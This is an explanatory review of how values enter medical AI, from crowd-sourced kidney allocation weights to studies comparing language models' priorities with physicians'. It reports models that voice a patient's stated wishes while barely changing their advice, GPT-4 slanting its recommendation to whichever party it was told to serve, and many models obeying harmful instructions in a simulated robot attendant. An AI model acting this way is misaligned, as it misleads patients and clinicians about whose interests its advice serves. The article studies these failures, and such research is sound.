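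Two survey participants might both rank the heavy drinker lower, one because she expects alcohol to shorten the life of the new kidney and the other because she blames him for his illness. If a doctor then established that his drinking wouldn't affect the transplant, only the first participant would need to change her answer. The Bradley–Terry score can't distinguish the two participants because it records only their choices. According to the position paper, many people in interviews also used cut-offs instead of adding up points. Someone might rule out any patient who would gain less than a year of life, whatever else was in that patient's favour.

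The researchers also surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary systems. One couldn't explain its decisions, one explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one mirrored how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem. Participants were told to assume that all three were equally accurate. The main results were:

- 86.6% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system.
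- A statistically significant majority preferred it in five of 16 uses, including medical allocation, bail decisions and advice on moral dilemmas. People were least likely to care which system they got for tasks such as predicting the weather.
- For kidney allocation and self-driving cars, more than a quarter called it essential that the system decide much as they would with enough time and information. About another quarter called this very desirable.
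- Most participants considered accuracy essential in both of those uses.

The descriptions probably favored the human-like system, because they said it resembled "a thoughtful, informed person", while the alternative could feel "foreign". High stakes also increased the importance of a clear explanation by 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.37 for similar reasoning, so some participants may mainly have wanted to understand the system. The survey asked about imaginary products, so it can't show how much people would rely on a real one.

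Mirroring also works better for a personal assistant than for a kidney exchange, which serves patients who reason differently. If the exchange copied one doctor's reasoning, it would have the same problem as triage software set to one medic's priorities. If it combined many people's reasoning, someone would still have to decide what happens when they disagree.

### Who is asked and what may count

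Averaging the public's choices can leave a minority with no influence. In the tie between the two 30-year-olds, 30% of people would choose the heavy drinker, but the software would reject him every time. Boerstler and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues' concerns about the fairness of combining a varied population's moral preferences. They also cite Rogowski and John, who argue that common ways of doing this may not lead to equitable allocation.

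Using the weights only to break ties protects the total number of transplants, but an unpopular patient with a hard-to-match blood type still loses every tie. An exchange could give him a better chance by settling ties with a lottery weighted by public support, which he would win 30% of the time. People who believe one patient clearly deserves the kidney more would dislike leaving the choice to chance, but a lottery is easier to defend when the public is almost evenly divided.

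The preferences may also be prejudiced. Freedman and colleagues left race out of the patient descriptions so that the software couldn't learn to use it, and they acknowledge that subtler bias could remain. Asking the public which attributes are acceptable does little to keep prejudice out. In the first survey, nine people wanted criminal record to count and four wanted it excluded, and it was dropped because other attributes were more popular. The later studies of instability included past crimes, obesity and the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, a criterion that would rank many disabled people last.

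Researchers influence the answers even when they try to let the public choose which factors should count. Freedman and colleagues mentioned age as an example in their question, and 80 of the 100 participants then listed it. The researchers recruited both groups online and didn't seek out kidney patients or donors. They regard the work as a proof of concept and say that a real kidney exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, with expert advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer.

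The nursing-home study shows the value of asking a wider range of people, because the relatives raised a privacy problem that concerned them directly. It doesn't settle how much weight each group's views should get. If the 23 participants had voted on what the robot may report, the 13 caregivers and therapists could have outvoted everyone else, including the residents whose secrets the robot might reveal.

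Professional ethics offers a way to limit what a vote can decide. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors should allocate scarce resources by medical need and likely benefit, and should not consider social worth or a patient's contribution to his or her own illness. The exchange would then have to ignore the second 30-year-old's drinking unless it affected how well the transplant was likely to work, which would leave the first patient's skin cancer as the only difference. When two 30-year-olds both rarely drank, the scores imply that 81% of people would choose the one without cancer. The kidney would therefore go to the heavy drinker, reversing the original result.

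Professional codes leave some disputes unresolved. Experts can write their own prejudices into the rules, and a code may be vague on the questions that divide the public. For example, age already has some influence on kidney allocation in the United States, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should count only as a sign of how long a transplant will last. But a written limit is public, so patients can challenge it before it affects who gets a kidney.

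Limits may also make people more willing to delegate. In *Position*, Keswani and colleagues cite research in which military medics would hand decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, provided the level of risk was professionally acceptable. Medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured his or her own group. A kidney exchange could similarly use professional rules to exclude some attributes, public preferences to rank patients on the others, and a lottery to decide the closest cases. A nursing home could let residents and staff vote on when the robot knocks and how much it chats, but not let a majority make it report a private conversation.

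## The values that language models bring to medical decisions

The kidney researchers asked people about their values before building any into the software. A hospital that connects a robot to a general language model can skip that step, but the robot will still apply values. Suppose the woman whose tablet makes her dizzy asks such a robot whether she needs to take it. The robot may begin with her risk of a stroke or of a fall, and it may urge her to take the tablet or suggest that she ring the prescriber. Each answer favours some values over others, even if nobody at the hospital has considered which.

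### Where the values come from

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces how values enter a model at each stage of its development and use. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, so its values depend partly on which texts they include and remove. People then write example answers and rank the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

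Some developers also write down principles for their models. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes instructions to weigh people's self-determination, protection from harm, wellbeing and equal treatment. Whoever deploys the model adds standing instructions, called a prompt, that users usually don't see. The user's wording matters too, so a patient who asks how to stop a tablet safely may get a different emphasis from one who asks whether stopping is dangerous.

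Yu and colleagues showed how the prompt can change a model's advice, using the case of a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no known disease. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a test, below the usual American cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 that many other countries use. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to act for the boy's doctor, his insurer or his parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended hormone treatment when acting as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay when acting as the insurer's representative. A reader who saw only one of these answers could easily mistake it for a neutral reading of the evidence.

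### A robot in a rheumatology clinic

Hospitals that put language models into robots have so far given them limited tasks. In *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication*, van 't Klooster, Capasso and colleagues (2026) tested a Furhat robot head that answered questions about osteoarthritis in a Dutch hospital. The robot converts a patient's question to text, and an OpenAI model searches for the answer on medical websites that the rheumatology department has approved. The rheumatologists also helped list the conversation topics and approved what the robot could say about them. The robot may explain the disease and its treatment but doesn't choose treatments for patients.

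Twenty-one patients and seven health professionals tried it and rated the experience at 2.13 and 1.89 on average, where 0 is neutral and anything above 1.5 counts as positive. The study had no control group, and the questionnaire covered usability rather than values.

Limiting the sources reduces factual errors, but it leaves some value choices to the model. An approved page may recommend both painkillers and exercise, but the model still determines which comes first in the answer and how strongly to warn about side effects. The designers made another value choice when they programmed the robot to mirror the emotion it detects in a patient's face. A frightened patient may therefore see a frightened expression on the robot, which some people would find sympathetic and others alarming.

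### Testing models on clinical dilemmas

Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who co-wrote the 2024 article, first studied triage. Harvard Magazine reports that he judged 200 pairs of simulated patients and compared his decisions with those of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. The models agreed with him on straightforward pairs but much less when both patients urgently needed care. One doctor's opinion is a limited standard, and in *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) called for an international effort to collect clinical decisions across many settings.

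His group has since built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 dilemmas for comparing models with doctors. A language model drafted 110 cases from published ones, and two physicians reviewed them all and rejected 60. Every case offers two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or letting him leave. Chandak and colleagues put each case to 12 models ten times and to 25 American physicians once.

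The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option received more than 70% of their votes. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors most. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because it compares one model's repeated answers with those of 25 different people. A single physician might also give the same answer each time, though probably less reliably than a model, judging by the kidney studies.

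To estimate priorities, the researchers marked whether each option promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). For each principle, Δ is the first option's mark minus the second's. They then looked for the weights, w, that best explain a decision-maker's choices, where p is the probability of choosing the first option:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Suppose holding the patient promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, while letting him leave promotes autonomy and is neutral on beneficence. The difference between holding him and letting him leave is then +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. With invented weights of 0.6 for beneficence and 0.8 for autonomy, the right-hand side is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so this decision-maker would hold the patient about 27% of the time. A last step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

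Autonomy received 43.7% of the weight in the physicians' combined profile. Eight of the twelve models were no further from that profile than most individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%, even though it often takes precedence when the principles of medical ethics conflict (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*).

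The exact shares are less reliable than the models' distances from the physicians. When other physicians re-marked the options, they agreed with the original marks 70% of the time. Under the new marks, the order of the models by distance stayed roughly the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and might not represent doctors elsewhere.

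### Different wordings and different models

A model could be consistent only because it reacts to particular phrases. Chandak and colleagues tested this in three models by rewording the sentences that carried the moral conflict. Rewording changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, compared with 3% when they reran the original cases. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%. The models therefore respond more to content than to phrasing, though they kept their recommendation in about three quarters of cases after the values were reversed. The medical facts may have justified some of these unchanged recommendations.

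*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 60 yes-or-no dilemmas. Any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time on average. Meta's small Llama-3-8B approved only 16.7% of the proposed actions, while the other four approved between 38.9% and 44.4%. Some models also gave different answers when the same case was repeated. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer at least once in nine of the 60 cases over three identical runs, although the researchers had chosen the setting that minimises randomness. No clinicians answered the cases for the study. Half of the scenarios were 18 words or shorter, which gave the models little information.

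Opinion can split just as widely on a single patient. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia who refuses food supplements. When clinicians were asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Fourteen language models also disagreed, and some of them raised the hospital's legal liability, which the patient might not expect her adviser to consider.

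Researchers distinguish several ways a model could represent disagreement about values. It could describe the range of reasonable positions, adopt whichever perspective the user requests, or give each answer as often as people in some population do. Benchmarks such as *VITAL* (2025) test for these abilities. *VITAL* uses English-language health questions on which people hold different values, and its results suggest that models trained with current techniques may not represent those values well. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) compares ways of combining models, such as having a main model summarise answers from several others.

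On VALUEPRISM, the models described both sides well. Their written answers mentioned on average 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. But when the researchers removed the instruction to pick an option, about 99% of responses still recommended one.

### Mentioning a patient's values without acting on them

A robot may not change its advice much when a patient tells it what she wants. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, each with either one of 12 statements of the patient's preferences or none. In one statement, the patient said that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

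When the patient's preferences were not stated, GPT-5.2 gave an average rating of 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. All four models acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu calls this 3% to 7% of the possible shift, but the maximum shift on the scale is four points, so the correct range is about 13% to 27%. That range also fits the scores reported elsewhere in the article.

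A small shift isn't always a mistake. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same urgent test whatever she thinks about side effects, and a patient who wants to make her own decisions hasn't asked for milder treatment. The study is a pilot, with two cases and ratings that the models gave themselves, but it gives a good reason not to treat a phrase like "considering your wish to avoid side effects" as evidence that the wish affected the advice.

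Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better to the patient's values. Having it list those values first did not help. Having it either score each treatment against them or disclose its own leanings moved the advice in the expected direction for five of eight preferences instead of four. None of the changes was statistically significant.

### Whether disclosure affects trust

The psychiatrist and ethicist Rebecca Brendel told the HMS Center for Bioethics (2025) that "physicians, patients and health systems are operating in the dark" about the values that language models bring to medical decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, trainee general practitioners commonly described the models as ethically neutral tools. A doctor who believes this has no reason to check whether a model favours aggressive treatment.

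Goldberg and colleagues, including Kohane, propose "Values In the Model" labels, which work a little like nutrition labels. A label would show how a system resolves a library of value conflicts and whose choices its own most resemble. For example, it might show that when most insurers and most patients disagree, a model's answer usually matches the insurers'.

No published study appears to have tested whether patients' or clinicians' trust in a medical language model changes when they see such a label, can adjust the model's values, or learn that somebody had hidden them. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with Bhat and colleagues' search robot and the military triage software, but these varied how closely a machine followed people's priorities, not what the researchers told people about its values.

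Disclosing a model's values could change how much doctors rely on it. A doctor might rely less on a model once she knows that it gives autonomy little weight, which would be useful if her patient cares about autonomy. She might also trust the model more because its maker seems candid, and check its advice less. Researchers could test this by showing doctors the same recommendations with an accurate label describing the model's values, another model's label, or no label, and counting how often the doctors overrule advice that conflicts with what the patient has said she wants.

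### Four remedies and what they cost

Developers and hospitals could deal with a model's values in at least four ways. The table applies each to the woman with the tablet.

| Remedy | Who chooses the values | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, published default | The developer | Recommend the tablet, and disclose that it generally puts preventing illness above avoiding side effects |
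| Hospital settings | The hospital | Explain the risk, accept her refusal and offer to contact the prescriber |
| Adaptation to the patient | The patient, as far as the model understands her | Ask what worries her most, then suggest a lower dose because she fears falling |
| Several positions, no recommendation | Whoever selects the positions | Give the case for taking the tablet, stopping it or asking for a lower dose |

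**A fixed default** is predictable, and outsiders can examine it. Its main drawback is uniformity. An opinionated doctor affects her own patients, who can ask another doctor, but a popular model may give the same slanted advice in thousands of hospitals. Chandak and colleagues found that the 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but this doesn't help a patient who has access to only one model.

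A label with one overall score could also mislead, because GPT-5.2 was a full point more aggressive in Basu's heart case than in the cancer case. Labels need regular updates, since a new version of a model may behave differently. Testers would also have to replace their cases regularly, because developers may end up training models on them.

A hospital can keep a model from changing by running its own copy. In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) ran their own copy of Vicuna, a small model anyone can download, for a robot in a Paris geriatric hospital. The robot answered far better than it had without the model, but about a quarter of exchanges still failed.

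Older and smaller models may also be less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions in a simulation of a robot attendant. The median violation rate was 72.8% for downloadable models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. Among the downloadable models, size and release date mattered most. Any attendant should refuse these instructions, so the results don't show how the models would handle a real dilemma.

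**Settings chosen by a hospital** let a robot follow local law and custom, which Kohane favours, but the hospital also has its own interests. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system tuned by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Both recommendations are medically defensible, so the patient would have trouble detecting the motive.

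The settings may also not work as intended. When Kohane gave the models examples of his triage decisions, GPT-4's decisions moved closer to his, but Claude's moved further away. Nakao and Takemoto's protective prompt reduced violations only modestly among the least safe models. A hospital would therefore have to test each setting on each new version of a model, much as the triage researchers had to check whether a model followed a medic's priorities.

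Adapting to the patient fits the principle of autonomy best. A robot can ask a conscious patient what she wants, which the predictors proposed for unconscious patients cannot do. Asking takes time, and her answers are private information that the hospital has to protect. The more careful prompts in Basu's study added two to six seconds to each answer, which is a long pause in conversation. Van 't Klooster and colleagues had already programmed their robot to say that it was thinking while it waited for the model.

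The questions can also influence the patient. Basu cites a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models may subtly steer patients towards particular values. If the robot asks the woman whether she cares more about independence or safety, she may start to see her tablet as a choice between the two, when she wanted a drug that didn't make her dizzy. A model that adapts too readily would also tell her whatever she wanted to hear.

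**Presenting several positions** leaves the most of the decision to the patient, but it also requires the most effort from her. Somebody still has to choose which positions to include, and a model can favour one by giving it more space. On VALUEPRISM, the models tended to write more about the values behind their own recommendation. A hospital could ask several models with different priorities, an arrangement Chandak and colleagues call a jury, but it would have to pay for every answer and wait for the slowest. It would also have to decide which models to include and whether their votes count equally.

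Many people consult an adviser to get a recommendation. The woman with the tablet thinks clearly and could talk through three positions with her prescriber the next day. But if she told the robot that one side of her face had gone numb, it should tell her to call an ambulance.
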